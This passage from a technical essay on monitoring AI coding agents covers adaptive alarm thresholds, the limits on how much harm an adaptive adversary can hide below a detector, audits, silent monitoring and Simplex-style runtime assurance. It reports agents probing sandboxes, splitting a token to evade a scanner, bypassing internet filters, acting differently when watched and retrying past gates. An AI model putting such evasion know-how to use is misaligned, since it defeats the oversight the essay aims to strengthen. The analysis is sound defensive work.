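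Reviewers' verdicts (labels) arrive late. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) handles this delay by basing each update on the newest available outcome, which belongs to a forecast made h steps earlier. This matches each outcome to the correct forecast, but the threshold still responds to old conditions.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a software update raises normal scores by 1.5. The false-alarm rate jumps from 1% to 20%, and the threshold should rise by 1.5 to correct it. If labels arrive 500 steps late, the threshold doesn't change for the first 500 steps. Then the 500 labels from that period arrive one after another with a 20% alarm rate, and with η = 0.1 they raise the threshold by 500 · 0.1 · 0.19 = 9.5. The threshold falls by only 0.001 per quiet step, so undoing the excess takes at least 8,000 steps, or 3.4 hours, and the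 monitor detects almost nothing in the meantime. With η = 0.01, the same labels raise the threshold by 0.95, and the threshold approaches the right value without overshooting.

Some labels take much longer than 500 steps to arrive. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, 54 days later. Labels can also be wrong. In some cases, an agent had contacted an outside service, but the contact was judged to have failed because the agent did not get the information it wanted.

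Reading only the sessions that raised alarms creates a less visible problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 100 were off-task, and the signal appeared in 40 of these and in 198 normal sessions. If the signal triggers the alarm, reviewers read 238 sessions and find that 83% of the alarms were false. This gives them a good reason to raise the threshold, and they see no evidence against raising it because the 60 off-task sessions that the alarm missed are among the 9,762 that nobody read.

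The remedy is to review a random sample of quiet sessions as well. A sample of 500 would contain about three of the 60 misses. Each sampled session represents about 19.5 quiet ones, so finding three misses would give an estimate of 59. This estimate is rough, and the sample has a 5% chance of containing no misses. If misses were ten times rarer, that chance would be about 74%. A random sample also helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad session without an alarm pointing to the suspicious step.

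### Slow drift and integral windup

A threshold that adapts to the scores can also adapt to worsening behavior. Suppose the coding agent gradually reads more customer files than it needs, so that its suspicion score rises by one standard deviation every 1,000 steps. To keep up, the threshold has to rise by 0.001 standard deviations per step, which with η = 0.1 takes an alarm rate of only 2% instead of 1%. After 3,000 steps, the scores are three standard deviations above where they started, and the reviewers have seen only a few dozen extra alarms. An attacker could exploit this deliberately, but the threshold adapts just as easily to accidental drift.

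A company can guard against drift by comparing current scores with those from a fixed reference period, or by requiring a person to approve any threshold that differs from the last audited one by more than a set amount. With such a limit, the long-run guarantee no longer holds, but that seems a reasonable trade-off.

The opposite failure, which engineers call integral windup, happens when the rule keeps adjusting even though its corrections no longer have any effect. A heater with integral control may run at full power on a very cold day without reaching the set temperature. The sum of errors keeps growing, so when the weather turns mild, the heater stays on long after the room is warm enough.

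A rule that adjusts an alarm threshold automatically can keep lowering it after reviewers have reached their limit. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day, and a session raises an alarm if its score is more than 1.88 standard deviations above the mean for normal sessions. About 300 normal sessions a day then raise alarms, which is as many as the reviewers can read. Audits show that the reviewers catch 60% of bad sessions, while the target is 90%. Each day the rule lowers the threshold by half the shortfall of 0.30, which is 0.15 standard deviations. The extra alarms go unread, so the share of bad sessions caught doesn't improve, and the rule keeps lowering the threshold by the same amount. After ten days the threshold is 0.38, and about 3,500 normal sessions a day raise alarms.

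Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem quickly. Even if they caught every bad session, they would exceed the target by only ten percentage points, so the threshold would rise by 0.05 a day and take 30 days to recover. The usual fix is to stop adding up errors while the actuator is at its limit. Here, the company would freeze the threshold whenever alarms go unread. Conformal PID instead makes its integral correction steeper as errors accumulate.

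### Deployment as the adjustable quantity

Thresholds and permissions change what an agent may do in each session, but a company can also change the number of sessions. Suppose an agent causes a serious failure in one session in 10,000, and the company needs a day to notice and respond. At 100,000 sessions a day, the expected number of failures in that time is ten. At 1,000 sessions a day, it is 0.1. But the smaller deployment produces evidence more slowly. The company needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, which takes about seven hours at the larger scale and a month at the smaller one.

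OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case of this kind. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then submitted them on GitHub. Another time, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an access token. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

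OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. A new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions instead of single steps. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. The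 first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often.

OpenAI gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was. The replay also has the labelling problem described above. It used only situations in which OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved, so it left out failures nobody had noticed.

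In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it also stopped research workloads that let models run code or reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. This is a finer adjustment than shutting everything down, because work in secured environments can continue while the rest is paused.

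A broader pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in the filtering of domain name requests and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitor detected this after about 15 minutes, and a reviewer began to look at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Before resuming, it required confirmation that the gap was closed and further attempts to break out of the system. It also decided not to resume training that model, although the training had correctly penalised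 the behaviour.

OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Training and internal use had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had set teams of its own agents to attack the research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

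The evidence for resuming comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which set the conditions and decided when it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

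## Detection when the agent or an attacker adapts to the monitor

CUSUM and the rules that adjust its threshold assume that bad behaviour looks the same whichever monitor a company runs. In practice, the monitor may change that behaviour in three ways.

An outside attacker can plant many invoices and see which lead to an upload. Every blocked attempt gives the attacker some information about the monitor. In published tests of defences for language models, attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed far more often than attackers who don't.

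The model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being monitored. Lu (2026) warns of this in *Safe AI Evaluation* but gives no measurements. An agent that behaves well whenever a monitor is running does no harm as long as the monitoring never stops. But its record in monitored tests is a poor guide to what it will do on a machine where the sensor has failed.

The third way requires no bad intent. If a company keeps the version of its agent that sets off the fewest alarms, it may be selecting for bad behaviour that the monitor doesn't recognise.

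### How much harm can hide in normal variation

Suppose the amount of data the coding agent sends out varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and an attack raises the average by d units. Each step then adds d²/2 to the evidence, measured as KL divergence. After n independent steps,

total evidence = n · d² / 2

total effect = n · d

Halving d halves the effect per step but cuts the evidence per step to a quarter. Keeping the total evidence over n steps at 0.1 requires d = √(0.2/n), which gives a total effect of √(0.2·n).

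| Steps | Shift per step | Total hidden effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.045 | 4.5 units |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 45 units |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00045 | 447 units |

The total that can stay hidden grows with the square root of time, so the average per step falls. If one unit is 2 megabytes, about 9 megabytes can go undetected in 100 steps and about 89 megabytes in 10,000 steps, which take about four hours at 1.53 seconds each.

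Pinsker's inequality translates the figure of 0.1 into error rates. For any detector,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ √(total evidence / 2)

With evidence of 0.1, the right side is √0.05, or about 0.22. A monitor that flags 1% of normal sessions can therefore flag at most 23% of these bad ones, however much computation it uses. For normally distributed data, even the best possible monitor flags only 3%, so KL divergence can be a loose guide to detectability. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses it because exact error rates are generally hard to calculate, but cautions that it may be a poor measure of stealth over a finite period.

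By the same formula, halving the variation in the agent's normal traffic would halve the amount of data that could be hidden in it, so narrow and repetitive jobs are easier to monitor. Combining evidence across sessions also reduces how much can be hidden. If an attack affects 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps each, a monitor that scores each session separately could miss 45 units in every one, or about 45,000 in total. A monitor that adds up the evidence from all ten million steps could miss about 1,400.

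The same square root appears in research on hidden radio messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved that the length of a message that can pass unnoticed through a noisy channel grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions. It required the observer's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities to add up to at least 1 − ε, which is the same as limiting the difference in Pinsker's inequality to ε. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) limited the KL divergence directly and found the same growth.

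### The limit for a monitor that runs continuously

CUSUM has no fixed number of steps, so the relevant quantity is the harm done before the alarm. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who knows the false-alarm run length γ and chooses the shift accordingly. They define damage as the shift multiplied by the average detection delay. For a threshold h, the exact formulas are

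run length = (2/d²) · (e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/d²) · (e^(−h) + h − 1)

For a run length of 10,000 steps, these formulas give the following figures.

| Shift d | Average delay | Damage before the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 steps | 15 units |
| 0.2 | 217 steps | 43 units |
| 0.03 | 2,560 steps | 77 units |
| 0.01 | 5,640 steps | 56 units |
| 0.001 | 9,360 steps | 9 units |

The damage is greatest at a shift of about 0.03, because larger shifts trigger the alarm sooner and smaller ones do little harm before a chance alarm ends the session. Lorden's approximation of the detection delay, ln(γ)/KL, is unreliable for small shifts. It gives 460 steps for a shift of 0.2, about twice the exact figure, and 184,000 for a shift of 0.01.

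The greatest possible damage is about 0.77·√γ, where γ is the run length between false alarms, and this weakens the case for making false alarms rare. Raising the run length from 10,000 steps to 56 million, so that 1,000 agents set off one false alarm a day, only about doubles the detection delay for an attack with a shift of one standard deviation. But against an adversary who adapts to the run length, the same change raises the worst-case damage about 75-fold, from 77 units to about 5,700.

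*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extended the analysis to discrete time. If the shift shrinks fast enough as the run length grows, the detection delay grows in proportion to the run length rather than to its logarithm. The alarm is then hardly more likely during an attack than during normal work. The same happens if the behaviour becomes slightly more variable while its average stays the same. Both papers assume independent observations and a shift that stays constant once it begins.

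### Detectability in industrial control

Control engineers studied hidden attacks on power grids and water networks well before anyone monitored AI agents. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled such systems with linear equations and assumed an attacker who knows everything about them. An attack is undetectable if some normal operating condition would produce the same readings, which puts the attack and that condition in one cell in Mahran's sense.

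A static monitor checks each set of readings separately, while a dynamic monitor also checks whether successive readings fit the system's equations. The static monitor misses every attack that changes only the system's internal state, since each reading looks possible on its own. The dynamic monitor is much harder to deceive because a false signal has to fit the equations at every moment. For a coding agent, the closest parallel is checking single commands versus checking the whole trace.

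In real plants, noise gives an attacker extra room. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, considered an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine while the controller estimates the machine's state with a Kalman filter. The controller may use any detection method. They measure stealth by ε, the average evidence per step over a long period. For a system with one sensor, the attack can increase the squared prediction error by at most δ − 1 times its normal value, where

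δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ

An ε of 0.1 allows an increase of 77%, 0.01 allows 21%, and 0.001 allows about 6.5%. For small ε the increase is roughly 2√ε, which is again a square root. But ε is a rate, so evidence accumulates with each step. At 0.001 per step, the total reaches 10 after 10,000 steps, so the attack doesn't stay hidden indefinitely.

If ε is zero, the attacker can't increase the error. This depends on an assumption that rules out the perfectly hidden attacks Pasqualetti and colleagues describe. Bai and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the equations and the normal commands gains nothing by also knowing the machine's state, so keeping the state secret would not reduce the worst-case error.

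### Which assumptions hold for agents

Pinsker's inequality carries over fully because it holds for any two probability distributions. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the monitor counts only what each step adds to the evidence from earlier steps.

The theory's assumptions of linear equations, normally distributed noise and an attacker with complete knowledge don't carry over. An attacker who plants an invoice doesn't know exactly how the coding agent's normal work varies, so an attack meant to stay below the limit may exceed it. The company doesn't know exactly how that work varies either, and its monitor will fall short of the theory's ideal detector. Itkin's learned hallucination score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence available per token. A monitor that lost the same share of the evidence would let about twice as much harm pass, since 1/√(0.78/3.5) is 2.1.

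The square-root limit applies when bad behaviour slightly shifts a signal that varies anyway. If bad behaviour leaves the signals unchanged, the monitor gets no evidence and the total hidden harm can grow in proportion to time. If it involves an event that never happens in normal work, the first occurrence reveals it. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that the square-root law for hidden messages also fails for some channels, such as those that carry information in the timing of a queue. Two parties can send hidden information through such a channel at a steady rate if they share a large enough secret key.

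### Harms that cannot be spread out

An attacker can do some kinds of harm with a single action, such as deleting the billing database, sending a large payment or making private files public. Delaying the action for a month doesn't make it less conspicuous when it comes. For indivisible harms like these, the square-root limit matters less than whether a check detects the action before the harness carries it out.

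Harm that can't be split into smaller parts can still barely change the signal the company measures. A private key takes up a few kilobytes, so a monitor that measures only traffic volume would miss its theft. Counting uploads isn't much better. If normal work includes one upload to an unfamiliar address per 1,000 steps, about ten occur in 10,000 steps, and adding between one and two more produces evidence of only 0.1. A single extra upload could contain the whole customer archive. The company therefore has to check what each upload contains, and use statistics for harms that build up gradually, such as overcharging many customers by a few cents.

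### Capping the cumulative effect

For gradual harms, a company can cap the running total. For example, the coding agent might be allowed to send at most 50 megabytes a day to outside addresses without approval. The cap applies no matter how evenly the agent spreads the traffic, and it doesn't require a model of normal behaviour.

A data cap's period matters as much as its size. A daily cap of 50 megabytes allows 1.5 gigabytes in 30 days. By the square-root formula, about 1.2 gigabytes could pass an ideal monitor undetected in that time, so over a month the cap would add no protection beyond that monitor's. The company would also need a monthly cap, and both caps would have to cover all sessions and sub-agents together, or the total could grow with their number.

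Caps also interrupt legitimate work. If the billing job sends out far more data at the end of each month, someone has to approve the excess or set the cap so high that it offers little protection for the rest of the month. And caps work only for harms the company can count.

### Random audits

In a full audit, a reviewer examines everything recorded about a session, including records held outside the company. If the company audits a randomly chosen 2% of sessions and the reviewers recognise every bad session they audit, the chance that k bad sessions all go undetected is 0.98^k.

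| Bad sessions | Chance that all escape |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.2% |

Spreading harm over more sessions makes each session look more normal, but it also gives an audit more chances to find a harmful one. Audits therefore work well alongside a statistical monitor. They offer little protection against a single serious incident, and they find harm only after it has happened.

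The choice of which sessions to review has to be unpredictable, and preferably made after each session has ended, so that neither an attacker nor the agent can know which sessions won't be reviewed. If reviewers miss half the bad sessions they read, the chance that all 100 bad sessions go undetected rises from 13% to 37%.

The main expense is reviewers' time. Auditing 2% of 10,000 daily sessions means 200 audits a day. At 15 minutes each, they take 50 hours, or a full working day for about six people. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of only ten bad sessions, the company would have to audit 26% of sessions, which would take about 80 people.

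### Test inputs with a known response

Industrial controllers sometimes add a small test signal to their commands and check that it appears in the sensor readings. This can reveal a replay attack, in which someone plays back old readings to hide a change in the plant, because the old readings don't contain the new signal.

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that such tests do not help detect the worst-case attacker. In a linear system, the response to the test and the effect of the attack add together, so an attack that was invisible without the test signal remains invisible with it, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

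The proof doesn't apply to language models because they aren't linear, and an agent's response to a test may well depend on what else is influencing it. For example, Liu and colleagues found that a well-chosen user prompt made many more hidden system prompts distinguishable. A company could test its coding agent with an invoice containing a harmless instruction to contact an address the company owns. If the agent contacts that address, it has followed an instruction it should have ignored.

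The company can test its sensors in a similar way. It could open a marked file every hour and check that the access appears in the log. This would show if the log had stopped recording or was repeating old entries. The company could also test the monitor by replaying a recorded attack and checking for an alarm.

Tests take computing time, and staff have to keep the fake invoices out of the real accounts. Passing a test is weak evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested, so the tests have to resemble ordinary work and change regularly. Each test covers only the kind of behaviour its designer had in mind.

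### Designing the alarm for the hardest change

CUSUM requires the distribution of bad behaviour, f₁, which an adaptive adversary can change. One solution is to tune CUSUM to the bad behaviour that is hardest to detect. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) apply this to their earlier method for switching between sources of evidence that take more or fewer resources. For each source, the defender specifies a range of possible changes and identifies the least favourable one, which is closest to normal behaviour in a formally defined sense.

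Their example has three sources, each with a standard deviation of 1. The last column below uses ln(γ)/KL with a run length of 1,000.

| Source | True shift, unknown to the monitor | Range considered possible | Delay at the smallest shift in the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 55 steps |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 to 3.75 | 25 steps |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 14 steps |

A monitor given the true shifts would rely mainly on source 1. The robust monitor relies on source 3, which has the smallest true shift but the best worst case. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that, to a first approximation as false alarms become rarer, no method with the same limits on false alarms and on the use of each source has a shorter worst-case delay. In their single simulated run, the behaviour changed at step 50. By then, the robust monitor had used source 3 only six times, compared with 49 times for a monitor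 that used no other source. Both detected the change after similar delays.

Robustness makes detection of easy changes slower. Detection would take about two steps for source 1 if the true shifts were known. It takes about five for source 3, which is tuned to a shift of 1 when the true shift is 2.

The guarantee requires the shift to have a minimum size above zero. If an adversary can make the shift as small as it likes, the least favourable change is no change at all, so the detection delay has no upper limit. The company therefore has to decide which shifts are too small to matter and rely on a cap to limit the harm they can do over time. The proof also assumes independent observations and a known distribution of normal behaviour.

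Another option is to make the threshold harder to predict. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the false-alarm run length at random each period. An attacker then can't rely on the loose setting, but reviewers get more false alarms in the strict periods.

### Silent monitoring

An agent can learn what a monitor looks for from the commands the monitor blocks. In Lu's proposal for silent monitoring, the monitor collects tool calls, network activity and other records through a one-way channel. It doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write findings anywhere the agent can read them. The findings go to people, who may observe the session more closely, and can trigger a shutdown when the agent meets conditions set in advance.

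An agent that learns of the findings may recognise the monitoring and change its behaviour, which would make the evidence unrepresentative. The agent must also be unable to influence the channel, since keeping the findings secret is of little use if the agent can edit the log. Lu extends this requirement to agents that support the evaluation, so a company that uses a second agent to sort its alarms would also have to prevent that agent from altering the records.

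Lu acknowledges that if a monitor doesn't report its findings to the agent, those findings can no longer correct the agent. In Wang and colleagues' household test, warning the agent cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. A silent monitor would lose that improvement, and people or an automatic stop would have to intervene instead. Recording more detail and flagging more uncertain events also takes storage, computation and reviewers' time.

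Lu proposes the method for evaluation, where agents run in a contained environment and evaluators may let a failure continue to see what happens. A company can't do that with customer data, and Lu says that unsafe activity in deployment should be blocked or contained. A deployed agent could have both kinds of monitor. The harness would openly block a forbidden upload, while a suspicion score based on many steps would go only to the security team. The agent might still work out that it was being monitored, so Lu requires the controls to remain effective if it changes its behaviour to avoid detection.

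### Training pressure on the monitored signals

Keeping the monitor's findings out of the agent's rewards also matters during training and tuning. Suppose a company compares two versions of its coding agent. Version A has 100 bad sessions a month, of which the monitor catches 80. Version B has 150, of which it catches 60. Version B looks better by alarm count, but it has 50% more bad sessions, and the monitor misses 90 of them, compared with 20 for version A.

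Written reasoning is especially vulnerable to this kind of selection because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does. If the grader, the program or model that assigns the reward in reinforcement learning, penalises reasoning that mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. A developer can prevent this direct pressure by showing the grader only the actions and the final answer.

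A developer who doesn't grade the reasoning during training can't use training to correct bad intentions that appear only there. Training on the answers can still affect the reasoning, because it changes the same weights that produce the reasoning. For example, GPT-6 Astra's control over its written reasoning grew, and OpenAI doubts that direct grading of the reasoning was the cause.

A company that never trains a model from scratch can create the same pressure by fine-tuning one on its own logs. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the alarm flagged 238 and missed 60 of the 100 off-task ones. If the company treats the remaining 9,762 sessions as examples of good work, the training data include all 60 off-task sessions that the monitor can't recognise. A random audit of 2% of those examples would find about one of the 60 on average.

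## From monitoring to runtime assurance

Alarms, caps and audits limit the harm a coding agent can do, but a company that relies on them still can't state what the agent will never do. Runtime assurance begins with such a statement, for example that the agent's jobs never fill the server's disk. The company then has to argue that the statement holds even if the model behaves as badly as it can. This argument depends on a fallback that engineers have verified and a rule that switches control to it while it can still prevent the harm. Learned safety filters lack such a verified fallback.

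### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller does the work but is too complicated to verify. A simpler safety controller does the work less well, but engineers can prove what it will do. A decision module, which they also verify, chooses between the two in every decision period:

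1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out whether the safety controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the safety controller takes over.
4. Once the system has settled, the decision module may hand control back.

Step 2 depends on a distinction that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) makes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. It is recoverable if the safety controller in use, not just an ideal one, can keep the system safe from then on.

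The decision module must switch to the fallback before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable states, because the complex controller keeps control until the next decision. Suppose the module reads the server's free disk space every 10 seconds, and the agent's jobs can write at most 0.5 gigabytes per second. The fallback takes up to 20 seconds to stop the jobs, and they may write another 10 gigabytes in that time, so the server is recoverable while it has at least 10 gigabytes free.

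If the module switched at 10 gigabytes, it might read 11 at one check and leave the agent in control. By the next check only 6 gigabytes might be left, too little for the fallback. The switching boundary therefore has to be

10 + 0.5 · 10 = 15 gigabytes

The extra 5 gigabytes cover the most the agent can write in one decision period. This is a common way to set the boundary, and it requires only a maximum rate, not a prediction of the agent's behaviour. Disks have a maximum writing speed, but there is no comparable limit on how much data a single delete command can destroy. No boundary on the amount of remaining data would leave enough room, so for deletions the module has to examine the command itself.

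*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching test of this kind. The decision module computes what would happen if the complex controller's command ran for one control interval and the safety controller acted from then on. It accepts the command only if the system would stay within its limits throughout. This gives the complex controller more freedom than a worst-case margin does, but it requires a way to predict the command's effect. Such prediction is feasible for a motor with known equations and much harder for a script that the coding agent just wrote.

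In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that if engineers underestimate the set of recoverable states, the decision module switches away from the better controller too early. For a wheeled robot, they do most of the calculation beforehand and assemble the result for the current conditions while the robot drives. The decision then takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

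For step 4, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time so that the system is stable under the safety controller before the complex controller resumes control.

The guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the decision module could switch the module off, so it has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

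### Runtime assurance in aviation

An automatic system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground is a standard example of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the monitor checks whether the predicted flight path intersects the terrain. If it does, the backup controller has to take over early enough to avoid a crash.

The standards organisation ASTM first published F3269, a standard for such systems, in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is meant mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions that the usual certification methods can't cover, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a commercial component whose source code is unavailable. The manufacturer instead assures the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function. One stated benefit is that the manufacturer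 can upgrade the unassured function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the revision was in progress, explain two of its requirements. First, the trusted components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed, so a safety-critical autopilot needs an equally safety-critical monitor. Second, for every condition in which the complex function will operate, there must be a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer must develop it or rule out operation in that condition.

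ASTM did not write the standard for language models, but a company could apply the coverage requirement to its coding agent.

| Task | Monitor | Recovery | May the agent do it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a file in the repository | Log of file changes | Restore the file from version control | Yes |
| Upload to an unfamiliar address | None that can tell a new supplier from an attacker | Block the upload | No |
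| Replace the old billing job with a new one | Status of both jobs | None that anyone has tested | Not until there is a tested way back |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use language models or similar models. In this research agenda, the models help with perception and planning but never control the machine directly.

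### When the company upgrades the model

A company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year, and it can't redo the whole safety argument each time. Simplex seems to make this unnecessary, because the argument concerns the decision module and the fallback, not the model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, draft of September 2026) examines when this is true, with proofs but no experiments. In the paper, a "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, and a "gate" decides which of them run.

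A common way to certify a gate is to measure how often it wrongly approves a harmful action. Suppose the monitor of the coding agent approves 5% of harmful commands. The old model gave up after one rejection, so the figure of 5% described the risk well. The upgraded model rewrites a blocked command and tries again. If the monitor's mistakes on different versions are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions gets through is

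1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The monitor is as good as it was before the upgrade, but the new model can get past it by retrying, even without any intent to cause harm. If the monitor makes the same mistake on every version, retrying does not raise the chance of success. If nobody knows how the mistakes are related, the only safe upper bound is 5% times the number of attempts, up to 100%.

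The remedy is to certify the whole set of permitted actions. Before each decision, the gate determines which actions it would allow, and the relevant error is the probability that this set contains a harmful action. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the risk under the worst possible generator, even one that knows the gate's decisions and the true state of the system. A model that retries can still only choose from this set, so retrying adds no risk if every action in it is safe.

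This standard rules out most uses of a language model as a gate. An agent could write an unlimited number of commands, so if a monitor misjudges 5% of harmful ones, its permitted set almost certainly includes a harmful command and fails the standard. A fixed rule such as "connections only to these three addresses" is much more likely to meet the standard, provided the three addresses are safe.

A sound set is not enough to prevent harm. The agent must have no way to act except through the gate, and engineers must have verified the fallback. The gate also mustn't relax its checks on the strength of anything the model claims. A rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence would fail as soon as a new model always reported high confidence. With these conditions in place, the probability of any violation during a session is at most

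Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the probability that the gate ever misjudges the state of the system, ε is the risk that calculating the permitted set adds at each step, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. If a fixed rule calculates the set, ε is zero. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.5%, the risk is then at most 1.5% per session with any model, though a worse model would trigger the fallback more often and finish less work.

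For the coding agent, the hardest condition to meet is probably that nothing bypasses the gate. Toyoda and colleagues found several paths that most checkpoints don't cover, such as jobs handed to a scheduler. An upgraded model might use a path the old one never tried. Wan and colleagues also assume a single gate and leave open how to determine which actions are safe.

Their other theorem concerns situations that look alike. Suppose the agent asks to upload a file to an unfamiliar address, which belongs either to a new supplier or to an attacker. Let δ measure how different the gate's evidence is in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. If the gate wrongly refuses a share β of the supplier's uploads and wrongly allows a share α of the attacker's, then

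α + β + δ ≥ 1

With δ at 0.2, a gate that refuses only 10% of the supplier's uploads must allow at least 70% of the attacker's. Upgrading the model or improving the threshold doesn't change this. The company can have a person maintain a list of approved suppliers, allow only actions that are safe in both cases (such as saving the file internally), or hand the decision to the fallback.

### What a monitor that only halts can enforce

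Some proposals for language-model agents fall back on stopping the agent. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) observed an agent that refused in writing to delete a patient's record, then read the database and tried to run code that would delete the record. They propose a Simplex-style layer that compares what an agent says it will do with what it does, and can force it to stop. In a replay of recorded failures, the layer caught the violations and raised no false alarms on harmless runs. However, the test set had only four tasks, one of them legitimate, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

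In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair the violation. Such a monitor cannot enforce liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens.

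"Never write outside the repository" is a safety property. The monitor can hold each write, find the file's actual location, and halt the agent if that location is outside the repository. It must also check writes by any script the agent starts.

"Finish the task honestly" combines two harder demands. Finishing is a liveness property. However long the agent has gone without fixing the billing job, it might still fix it in the next step, so no step proves a violation. Halting the agent would guarantee that it never finishes. With a deadline, a monitor can detect the failure, but halting the agent at that point still leaves the job unfinished.

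Honesty is difficult for a different reason. Whether a report is honest depends partly on what the agent knew, which the record of its steps may not show. The company can enforce narrower rules, such as "never report that the tests pass unless the latest run passed". An agent could obey this rule and still mislead the developer by deleting the test that failed and running the rest again.

A verified fallback can do more than a monitor that only halts, because it can take corrective action. If the agent stops halfway through replacing the billing job, a fallback that restores the old job can ensure that the company eventually has a working one, which is a liveness property.

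### Why one layer may not be enough

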